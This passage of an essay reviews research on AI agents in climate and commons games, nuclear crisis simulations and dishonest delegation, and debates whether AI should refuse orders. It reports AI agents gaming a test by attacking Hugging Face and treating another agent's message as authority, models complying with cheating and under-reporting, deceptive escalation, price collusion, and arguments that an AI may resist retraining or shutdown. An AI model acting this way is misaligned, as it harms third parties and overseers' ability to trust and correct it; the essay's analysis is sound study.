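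The next table gives the results with medium climate damage. Scores closer to zero are better, and equal effort by all four countries would have scored −87.1. The promises range from 0 (no cut) to 1 (the largest possible cut).

| Penalty | Broken promises | Highest average promise by any country | Combined score, before penalties | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | Not reported | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56°C |
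| Low | 5 to 15 out of 69 | 0.68 | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48°C |
| Medium | None | 0.83 | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47°C |
| High | None | 0.32 | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48°C |

Even a low penalty helped, and a medium one ended cheating. Under a high penalty, the countries avoided ambitious promises. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that harsh enforcement can discourage countries from taking part. But warming peaked at almost the same level as under a medium penalty, so the countries must have cut emissions without promising to. The researchers ran each setting only three times, and scores under a high penalty varied widely, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

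The other countries also give up nothing to penalize an offender, because the simulator applies the penalties automatically. Barrett reaches a much less hopeful conclusion about repeated games, because countries in those games have to punish each other and often do better by forgiving the offender. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues show that penalties would help if somebody could be relied on to impose them. They describe their simulator as a proof of concept and note that the Paris Agreement relies on transparency and reputation instead of central sanctions.

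The choice of rewards can matter as much as enforcement. *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) used a much simpler model that tracks carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Each year, every agent could halve its economic growth rate, make renewable energy cheaper, do both or neither. If the agents did nothing, the economy stagnated and remained dependent on fossil fuels.

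When the agents shared a goal, they reached a future with low carbon and a growing economy in more than 90 per cent of the tests, but they rarely did when the researchers gave them opposing goals. The agents used the same learning method in both cases, so the difference came from their goals. A government that writes a mandate for its agent also chooses that agent's goals.

### Language models sharing a lake

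Language models can read a game's rules and discuss what to do, so they don't need thousands of simulated centuries to learn it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested them in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and can talk before the next month. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if less than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently.

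The five agents can catch 10 tons each a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. If they take 12 tons each, 40 tons remain and grow to only 80. Taking 12 each again leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month, the lake no longer holds the 60 tons needed for each agent to take 12.

Piatti and colleagues also wrote two mathematically equivalent versions, in which the agents shared a pasture or polluted a river. They ran each version five times and counted how often the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53 per cent of its runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (47 per cent), GPT-4-turbo (40 per cent), Qwen-110B (20 per cent) and GPT-4 (7 per cent). The other eight models in the main comparison never succeeded, and several of them used up the whole resource in the first month.

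The weaker models struggled in large part because they did not foresee the effects of their own catches. Groups lasted significantly longer when the researchers told the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Talking to each other reduced the agents' overuse by 21 per cent, and 62 per cent of what they said was negotiation.

The agreements were fragile when a new agent arrived. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer that had not seen what happened in those months and was told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs, the newcomer took a lot at first, but the others persuaded it to cut back.

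These models are now old, and later ones have done well on the same test. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated part of it in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and confirmed that large models, but not small ones, could avoid depleting the lake even without the extra advice. They also mixed a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and found that strong models could lead weaker ones to behave more like them. This suggests that a group does not always perform as badly as its weakest member, at least when all the members have the same instructions.

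### When free-riding pays

In GovSim, even a selfish agent will limit its catch if it plans ahead. Suppose that in the first month one agent takes 12 tons of fish while the other four take 10 each. The lake recovers to 96 tons, and the group can then take only 48 tons a month without shrinking the stock further. If the five agents share this loss equally, each catches 0.4 tons less per month. Over the remaining 11 months, the greedy agent loses 4.4 tons, more than the 2 it gained.

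A country that pays to cut emissions usually receives only a small part of the benefit. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a game with the same feature. Seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven share one pool, each token an agent contributes returns only about 0.23 tokens to that agent, so it always earns more by keeping the token.

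Each round, the agents also choose between two groups, each with its own pool. In one group, members can spend tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward costs 1 token and gives the recipient 1, while a punishment costs 1 token and takes 3 from the recipient. Every agent gets another 20 tokens for this stage and keeps any it doesn't spend. If all the agents contribute everything and none punish each other, each earns 52 tokens per round. If none contribute, each earns 40.

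Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran 15 rounds with each model. The agents could see what others had done but could not talk, and their labels changed every round, which made it hard to build a reputation. The prompts did not tell them whether to aim for a high individual or group score. The table separates models trained to reason step by step before answering from older models that answer directly. Free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

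| Model | Trained to reason | Average contribution out of 20 | Average earnings per round | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 37.0 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 43.7 | 7% |
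| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 43.5 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 39.8 | 69% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. People in the earlier experiment the game is based on contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama. The o1-mini agents joined the group with rewards and punishments 28 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-4o agents almost always did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily make models more cooperative.

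This is what the theory of free-riding predicts. A selfish agent that plans ahead should hold back in the lake game, but in the token game it should contribute nothing unless others will reward or punish it.

But o3-mini, tested at three levels of reasoning, contributed more as it reasoned more. This evidence is clearer than the comparison between different models, whose makers trained them differently in many other ways.

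The earnings of o3-mini show that higher contributions do not always leave a group better off. At the high setting, contributions of 12.6 tokens would have given each agent about 47.5 tokens per round without punishment. The agents earned 37.0, less than if none of them had contributed. Punishment must have destroyed about 10 tokens per agent per round. GPT-4o agents earned the most because they used rewards and almost no punishments. A climate agreement enforced by tariffs could have a similar problem if AI agents imposed tariffs too readily.

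### Language models running companies

*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, describes a game much closer to climate policy. Three companies and five investors play ten rounds, each representing a decade. In every round, each company decides what share of its capital to spend on reducing the risk of climate disasters. Disasters hurt every company, so each would prefer the others to pay. Spending also improves a company's environmental score, which investors can see when choosing where to invest.

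The researchers compared two language models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with agents trained by trial and error to maximise their own profits. They also trained a single agent to maximise the profits of the whole system. The language models spent far more on the climate than the agents maximising their own profits, and more than even the single agent did.

The prompt told each language model to maximise its own company's long-term growth, so this generosity went against its instructions. Supporters of independent agents might welcome that, but a government that had told its agent to protect national income would have less reason to, because the models spent more than even the common good required.

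Some of the extra spending probably came from poor arithmetic. When the researchers gave the models a table of costs and benefits for each option, the models spent less, though still more than the best amount for the whole system. The models also spent less when the researchers removed all mention of the climate but kept the payoffs the same. The original prompt called the agent a "Chief Sustainability Officer", which may have encouraged it to spend. An agent called a finance minister might behave quite differently.

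Allowing the companies to talk reduced their climate spending, whereas talking had helped in the lake game. More than half of what the companies said was about forming alliances, some of them against climate action. One company proposed "0% mitigation investment" to restore unity in the industry and maximise profits. The companies had been spending partly to attract investors, and talking let them agree to stop competing for them. Because the companies had been overspending, the researchers think the cut may also have brought spending closer to an efficient level.

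Agents that can talk to each other therefore won't necessarily work for the common good. In GovSim, all five agents needed the lake, so an agreement among them protected it. The companies, however, shared an interest in raising investors' money as cheaply as possible. Governments' agents might likewise agree on weak targets that suit all the governments involved but leave the harm to people who will be alive after those governments have gone.

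The investors' instructions also changed the outcome. The researchers gave the investors different motives in proportions taken from a survey of real investors, about half of whom saw no reason to invest in environmentally responsible companies. The companies then spent less on the climate. With GPT-4.1, which had seemed very generous when the investors had neutral instructions, they spent even less than the profit-seeking agents.

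The submission's main aim was to see whether language models could stand in for people in such studies. In its results, the models behaved more like people than the profit-seeking agents did, but the comparison involved only three people playing the game once.

### From simulated players to governments

The studies offer evidence of cooperation, such as Llama's contributions and the agents that kept the lake going, and evidence against it, such as o1-mini's behaviour and the companies that spent less on the climate once they could talk. None of these results can be generalised very far, because the same model could change its behaviour when researchers rewrote its prompt, gave it a calculator table or let it talk, and different models behaved differently in the same game. All of these language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding deals, at exploiting them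 or at both.

The models' training data may also include discussions of games like these. Textbooks and research papers have covered shared fisheries and public goods for decades, and many explain which choice is cooperative and which is selfish. Piatti and colleagues published the code for GovSim, so the training data of later models may include the game itself. A model may fish moderately because the game resembles accounts in its training data of how overfishing ends. It might show less restraint in a negotiation that no textbook describes, such as one over steel subsidies.

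Changing a game's story can help researchers tell whether a model is reasoning about the game or recognising it. In the company game, the models still favoured the cooperative option when the prompt didn't mention the climate, so that word alone did not explain their behaviour. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house that fills with rubbish, but kept the mathematics the same. Such changes make it harder for a model to rely on a familiar story, though a capable model may still recognise the problem's structure.

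Groups of copies of one model also have an advantage. Suppose five copies receive the same instructions and face the same choice. If one concludes that holding back is best, the others probably will too, so each can expect cooperation without having to trust the others. Tennenholtz's programs gained a similar benefit by checking that they were identical. An American and a Chinese agent, built by different companies and given different mandates, could not assume that they would reason the same way.

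The mixed groups in Curvo and colleagues' study are somewhat more realistic, but the agents in them still had the same instructions. The tests with conflicting goals are more relevant. In one, the greedy newcomer made GPT-4o groups fail more often, and in the other, by Rudd-Jones and colleagues, agents with opposing rewards rarely reached a good outcome. Both tests covered only a few situations, but they suggest that agents won't overcome a conflict between their mandates just because they can reason or talk.

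The games also leave out a lot of politics. An agent's decision to catch 10 tons of fish takes effect at once, and no fishing union can overturn it. The agents know the rules, and the simulator measures every catch correctly. Real governments disagree about how much each emits and who should pay for past emissions. Real countries also differ enormously in size, whereas the four in Moll-Elsborg and colleagues' simulator were identical. RICE-N has regions of different sizes, but warming reduces output by the same proportion in all of them.

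A more informative experiment would use current models from several companies and give each a different national mandate, with some countries gaining much more than others from a deal. Agents could break their agreements, and punishing a violator would also set back the agents that did the punishing. Halfway through, one government would order its agent to leave a treaty that the agent had negotiated. In the games described here, no agent receives a new order from its principal after play begins, so they do not test whether an agent would obey one.

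## Whether an AI system would refuse a harmful order

In Gawdat's example, a general orders an AI army to kill a million people, and they survive only because the AI disobeys. He expects any sufficiently intelligent system to refuse such an order, regardless of who built it or what its instructions are.

### Gawdat's argument from efficiency

Gawdat gives his reasons in The Diary of CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), the August interview with Bartlett. His argument has four steps:

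1. The universe tends towards disorder, and the role of intelligence is to bring order to it.
2. The more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes in doing so.
3. Killing a million people wastes energy, explosives, money and people, and destroying ecosystems is wasteful too.
4. A superintelligent AI would therefore do neither.

He calls this the minimum energy principle. In physics, the principle describes how certain systems settle into their lowest-energy state, like a ball coming to rest at the bottom of a bowl. It has no bearing on what an intelligent being will choose.

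Gawdat is also vague about what counts as order. One of his examples of disorder is a garden that turns into a jungle when nobody tends it. But a jungle is an ecosystem, and an AI that pursued this kind of order might clear it. Creating order in one place also takes energy and causes disorder elsewhere, as when a refrigerator cools food and heats the kitchen. Over the past two centuries, people have built farms, cities and power grids, emitting greenhouse gases as a by-product.

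The claim that intelligent beings waste less is more plausible. Gawdat points out that someone who can build a business for $200,000 won't spend $1 million on it. But both options in his example produce the same business. Efficiency means reaching a goal with fewer resources, so it doesn't determine which goal an AI has.

Suppose a government orders an AI system to take control of a valley where a million people live. The system could pay them $10 billion to leave, or kill them with weapons that cost $2 billion. If it only wants to save money, it will use the weapons. It will pay the residents if it also values each life at more than $8,000. That value has to come from its instructions or its training. Gawdat assumes the AI already values people when he lists them among the things a massacre wastes.

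His argument works better for a war between equals. Both armies would lose soldiers and money, so an AI that cared only about its own side's losses would still look for a settlement. Fearon's work on war starts from the same observation. But an attacker loses very little by attacking people who can't fight back, so efficiency gives them almost no protection. People who will live with climate change a century from now are in the same position.

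Bartlett saw part of this problem. He asked whether an efficient AI would object to the demands people make on health services, and Gawdat agreed that it would. Gawdat added that it wouldn't let Bartlett fly between London and California. Bartlett then suggested that it wouldn't want him to have children either, because that would be inefficient.

Gawdat replied that only humans think of life as a problem of scarcity. He said nature doesn't need to kill the tigers, it just needs more deer. The tigers eat the weakest deer and fertilise the trees, and the other deer eat the leaves. This reply gives the AI a new goal of having as much life as possible. That goal doesn't follow from efficiency, and it wouldn't protect everyone, since in Gawdat's example the herd does well while tigers eat its weakest members.

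Gawdat made a different argument in the Info-Tech Research Group interview. He described a curve on which people do more good as they become more intelligent, but start to do harm when they are clever enough to become politicians or corporate leaders and not clever enough to talk to their enemies. He expects much greater intelligence to be good again, but he offered no evidence for the curve. He also said that intelligence has no "polarity" and that people can use it to create abundance or to destroy everyone. If so, making a system more intelligent won't by itself make it good.

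Gawdat's comparison with Superman is more convincing. Superman could have become a hero or a villain, and he became a hero because of the parents who raised him. Gawdat thinks training data plays the same role for AI, and he hopes that AI systems will learn from the decent majority of people rather than from their leaders. But if an AI's values depend on its training, an army could train its own system to value obedience.

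### Whether better reasoners have better values

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligent AI could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like this than one with human values.

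Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding ways to reach a goal. He draws some support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. On Hume's view, an AI could believe that a massacre was wrong and still have no desire to avoid it.

Bostrom's argument can hold even if Hume is wrong. If some moral beliefs do motivate people, an AI might still have a desire that outweighs them. It might also be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs, or its mind might be so unlike ours that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

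The thesis is about which kinds of mind are possible, and Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, for instance, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis counts against Gawdat's claim that superior intelligence is good by definition, but the AI systems that people build could still be good. Bostrom suggests predicting how a particular system will behave by asking who will build it and what goals they will want it to have. If the builders are competent, a more intelligent system will be better at pursuing those goals. The builders of an AI army would be working for the general, so they would probably want it to obey the general's orders.

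Moral realists have the best reply to Bostrom. They believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, just as it is true that 7 × 8 = 56. Better reasoners make fewer mistakes in arithmetic, so they might also make fewer mistakes about morality and come to agree with one another. Some realists add that anyone who fully understood why a massacre was wrong would be motivated not to take part.

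The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. If he was right, a better reasoner might give up some goals because they are irrational in themselves, and carrying out a massacre could be one of them.

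Bostrom answers that Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, could still be an excellent planner. The man might, for example, be very good at moving all his dental work to Tuesdays. In the same way, an AI could be brilliant at planning a war while lacking whatever ability it needs to understand moral truths.

This answer depends on a narrow definition of intelligence. A moral realist could reply that planning well requires an agent to notice bad arguments and correct its own mistakes, and that an AI with those skills might apply them to its goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that Bostrom's replies to his critics assume that an AI could have stable and overwhelming final goals. Language models learn from a wide range of human writing and may not have such goals. They might be easier to persuade with moral arguments, whether good or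 bad.

Even if better reasoners do come to agree about morality, the AI army would have to reach that agreement before the general gave his order. Its conclusions might also surprise Gawdat. Philosophers who believe in moral truth still disagree about whether it is right to kill some people to save many more, and an AI that decided it was right might obey some of the general's orders. On climate, it might conclude that rich countries should give up far more than their voters would accept.

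### How often AI agents follow dishonest instructions

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and AI agents respond to instructions to cheat. In the game it used, a player rolls a die ten times, reports each result and earns one cent per point reported. A player who always reports a six earns 60 cents, while an honest player earns about 35.

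In one study, 390 participants wrote instructions for an agent that would report the rolls for them. Some asked for honest reports and others asked the agent to cheat as much as possible. The researchers gave the instructions to AI agents and to 975 other people, who earned more if they complied.

Both the people and the AI models nearly always complied when the instructions asked for honesty. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. Many of the people reported the rolls honestly, even though it cost them money. The difference remained when the researchers gave the people the instructions written for the models and gave the models the instructions written for the people.

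In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. They had to pay 35 per cent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. The AI agents followed about 60 per cent of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, people followed about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully.

The researchers then added warnings against cheating. An explicit ban on misreporting had more effect than a general reminder that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity", which was based on values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic claim to hold. The ban worked best at the end of each participant's own message rather than in the model's standing instructions. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating in the die game whichever warning it received, but the newer models were harder to influence. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers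 may have trained the newer models more heavily to please their users.

AI models refuse many harmful requests. Köbis and colleagues report that the leading commercial models have strong but imperfect safeguards against hate speech and advice on committing crimes. They also cite studies in which the same models agreed to write misleading medical information or malicious code. Cheating at dice for a few cents is a minor offence, and a model that does it might still refuse to kill anyone. The models in these experiments are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

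The tax task may be more relevant to climate policy than Gawdat's example of a massacre. A climate agreement depends partly on countries reporting their own emissions, and a government might tell its AI agent to under-report them. This is a lot like under-reporting income, which the AI agents did in most of their responses. A government that replaced its statisticians with AI agents could lose some of the people who would have refused such an order.

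A government might also get dishonest reports without asking for them. In other experiments with the die game, Köbis and colleagues varied how participants gave instructions to a machine, which was a simple program rather than a language model.

| How participants reported their rolls | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
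| Picked example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People were much more willing to cheat when they could set a goal and leave the details to a machine. A minister could likewise tell an AI agent to maximise economic growth without mentioning emissions reports. If the agent then falsified them, there would have been no harmful order for it to refuse.

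### AI leaders in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested something closer to Gawdat's scenario by putting AI models in charge of rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. The crises included competition for resources, threats to an alliance and fear that the other side was about to attack.

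On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its planned action and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on the battlefield, while a strategic attack targets the enemy's homeland.

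| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or threats | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides in total, counting both sides of the game against its copy, so the last row represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2's two games reached it because the simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to imitate an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large nuclear campaign in the other.

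The models never chose any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The most peaceful action they chose was returning to the starting position, which they did 6.9 per cent of the time. After one side took a nuclear action, the other reduced its own level of force only 25 per cent of the time.

Copies of the same model didn't make peace with each other either. The game between two copies of Claude went nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Gemini's went nuclear on turn 1 and ended on turn 9, and GPT-5.2's went nuclear on turn 6 and lasted the full 40 turns.

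These models often identified the danger they were in, which counts against Gawdat's claim that stupidity causes war. In one game, Claude noted that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then launched a large nuclear campaign, reasoning that backing down would encourage its rivals. As in Hume's account, a correct belief about the danger was not enough to make the model hold back.

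Time pressure also changed what the models did. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting can become dangerous in another, so safety tests need to include deadlines. However, the deadlines were tied to particular crisis scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

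Payne cites two earlier studies, both from 2024, which also found that language models tended to escalate. Rivera and colleagues found this in simplified conflicts. The models that Lamparth and colleagues tested were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are now well out of date.

Payne's games don't directly test refusal, because no human gave the models orders. Each model acted as the leader and could choose any option, including peace. The models also had no separate negotiation stage and could communicate only through signals that might be false. Gawdat's AI systems might do better if they could talk at length and check each other's claims.

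The design may have encouraged aggression too. Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of which was unpredictable, and in some scenarios he warned a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Every game also produced a winner. A model may have treated the crisis as a game to win or as role-play, and might act differently if real people could die. Gawdat could add that none of these models is superintelligent, but then he could not use evidence from existing systems to support his prediction either.

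### Whether governments would choose a system that refuses

A government will probably test an AI system before relying on it, so a tendency to refuse orders could affect whether the government buys it. In an additional study, Köbis and colleagues examined a similar choice. Participants saw how various agents had reported die rolls and then picked one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

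Payne's results suggest why an army might also prefer a system that obeys. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. It lost all of those games against the other models, despite having more nuclear power. In games with a deadline, where it was willing to use its weapons, it won 75 per cent. Opponents might likewise escalate against a country whose AI was known to refuse nuclear orders.

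Payne also cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable when it relies on an automated system, because humans have less control over whether to carry it out. The threat would lose that advantage if the AI might refuse.

Governments might still want an AI that refuses some orders. A president who feared a coup would want the army's systems to reject commands from rebellious officers. A government might also accept limits on its own orders if its rivals accepted the same limits and everyone could check them.

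Such limits could help with treaties. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make its promises credible by adopting a final goal of keeping its past commitments and letting others verify that it has this goal. Other countries would then have less reason to fear that it would abandon a climate agreement. But if voters later elected a government that had promised to leave the agreement, the agent would refuse to carry out their decision.

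### The case for and against override

The best argument for letting AI systems refuse orders is that people already do. A ruler who wants to commit an atrocity needs soldiers, police officers and officials to help, and some of them will refuse. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people rejected most of the instructions to cheat fully, even when refusing cost them money. If a ruler could replace those people with machines that almost always complied, one of the oldest protections against tyranny would disappear. An AI that refused to take part in a massacre would restore some of that protection.

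The main argument against letting an AI system override orders is that it may be wrong. Suppose an army gives its AI system 10,000 orders, 10 of which would lead to atrocities. The system recognises 9 of those 10 but mistakes 1 per cent of the acceptable orders for atrocities. It would refuse about 109 orders, about 100 of them by mistake.

How much the mistakes matter depends on what the system does when it refuses. If it stops and asks a second officer or a judge to review the order, the army has about 100 delays and a chance to prevent nine atrocities. That chance could be well worth the delays. If the system instead takes control from its commanders each time, the army faces about 100 unjustified mutinies.

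AI systems could also all make the same mistake at once. When one soldier misjudges an order, others may see it differently, but an army that ran on thousands of copies of one model could misjudge it everywhere. An enemy that found a way to make the model misclassify ordinary orders as atrocities could disable the whole army.

An AI system that would refuse a harmful order might also be difficult to correct. Bostrom argues that an agent will usually have a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is less likely to achieve them if it stops pursuing them. It may also try to stay in operation for the same reason. It has these incentives whether or not its goals are good. An AI that refuses to let its government retrain it may be protecting a sound moral judgement or a serious mistake, and outsiders might not be able to tell which.

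Suppose an AI system that manages a country's electricity wrongly concludes that the nuclear power stations are about to fail. It refuses to keep them running, and coal plants replace the lost power. If ministers can overrule the system, the country burns extra coal for a few days. But if the system regards their order as a danger to the public and locks them out of the controls, the extra emissions could continue for months.

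One compromise is to let an AI refuse an order but not act against the people who gave it. The AI would refuse openly, and they could still question it, retrain it or switch it off. This makes mistakes much easier to correct. But a general could then give the job to another system, so Gawdat's million people would be safe only if the other systems refused too.

Gawdat's AI refuses the order and also negotiates with the enemy's AI without permission. This creates another risk, because the enemy's AI may be lying, and an army that stood down after a microsecond's conversation could be left open to attack. In Payne's games, Claude usually kept its word when the stakes were low, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents never adapted.

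In climate policy, a narrow rule might bring much of the benefit with less risk. Governments could require their agents to refuse any instruction to falsify emissions data, but still obey an open decision to leave an agreement. The agent wouldn't need to judge what was best for humanity, and voters would keep control of policy. The experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that an explicit ban like this would work better than a general appeal to honesty. But their ban worked best when they added it to each participant's instructions, and a government that wanted false figures could leave it out, so other countries would have to check that it was still in place.

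## What AI systems have done when they acted together without permission

For Gawdat's two armies to make peace, their AI systems would have to work together beyond their instructions and for the good of people outside the group. There is now strong evidence that AI systems can coordinate without permission, but in the best-documented cases they did so to pass a test or raise profits.

### The Hugging Face incident

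In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent in the test gets a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work alone.

Two reports from August 2026 describe what happened next: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

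About 1,200 agents began communicating on a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no human had told them to.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without using the intended weakness, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the flags. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got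 the flags, and the agents' scores did not improve.

METR used AI tools to label the reasons 100 of the agents gave for joining the attack. An agent could give several reasons, and the table shows the main ones. The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
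| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR noticed no free-riding among the agents, so in this respect they cooperated better than countries do. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the others could learn.

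But the agents lost little by being generous. An agent with an impossible task had almost no chance of passing, and many agents thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag. One volunteer reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". The agents were also not rivals, since one agent's success did not lower another's score. About 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of a single internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. In climate negotiations, by contrast, a country that cuts its emissions gives up real income, and the agents representing different countries may come from different developers and have conflicting mandates.

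Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A few refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped it. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people and that they were trying to mislead the scorer.

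OpenAI describes an exchange in which one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to do so. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. If an AI negotiating for a government had the same weakness, the other side could persuade it to depart from its mandate.

The AI systems' motives are less certain than the scale of what they did. METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and it expects that some of those agents' errors remain. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the text.

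### Sellers that keep prices high

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were not competing with each other, but even language models acting for rival sellers can cooperate, at the expense of the sellers' customers. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market with two firms, each with a GPT-4 agent setting its price. In each of 300 rounds, both agents chose a price, then saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit. They had no other way to communicate. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion to cooperate and no mention that its competitor was also a machine.

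The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices rose above the competitive level with both. One set included a reminder not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and it produced profits close to what a single owner of both firms could earn. The other included a note that a lower price usually sells more, and it led to lower prices than the first. Neither set looks like an instruction to collude, so a regulator who read them might find nothing wrong.

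Part of the explanation is that the agents tried to avoid price wars. They wrote plans for themselves after each round, and 239 sentences in those plans mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, according to an automated comparison. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with text from other runs that warned about price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

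The 2024 study used a model that is now old, but according to a revised version from August 2026, the findings also hold for GPT-5.2.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested what happens when the sellers use models from different developers. The market had four firms and ran for 200 rounds. Lee used the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with as little reasoning as each allowed. The product cost 1 to make, and the agents could not communicate.

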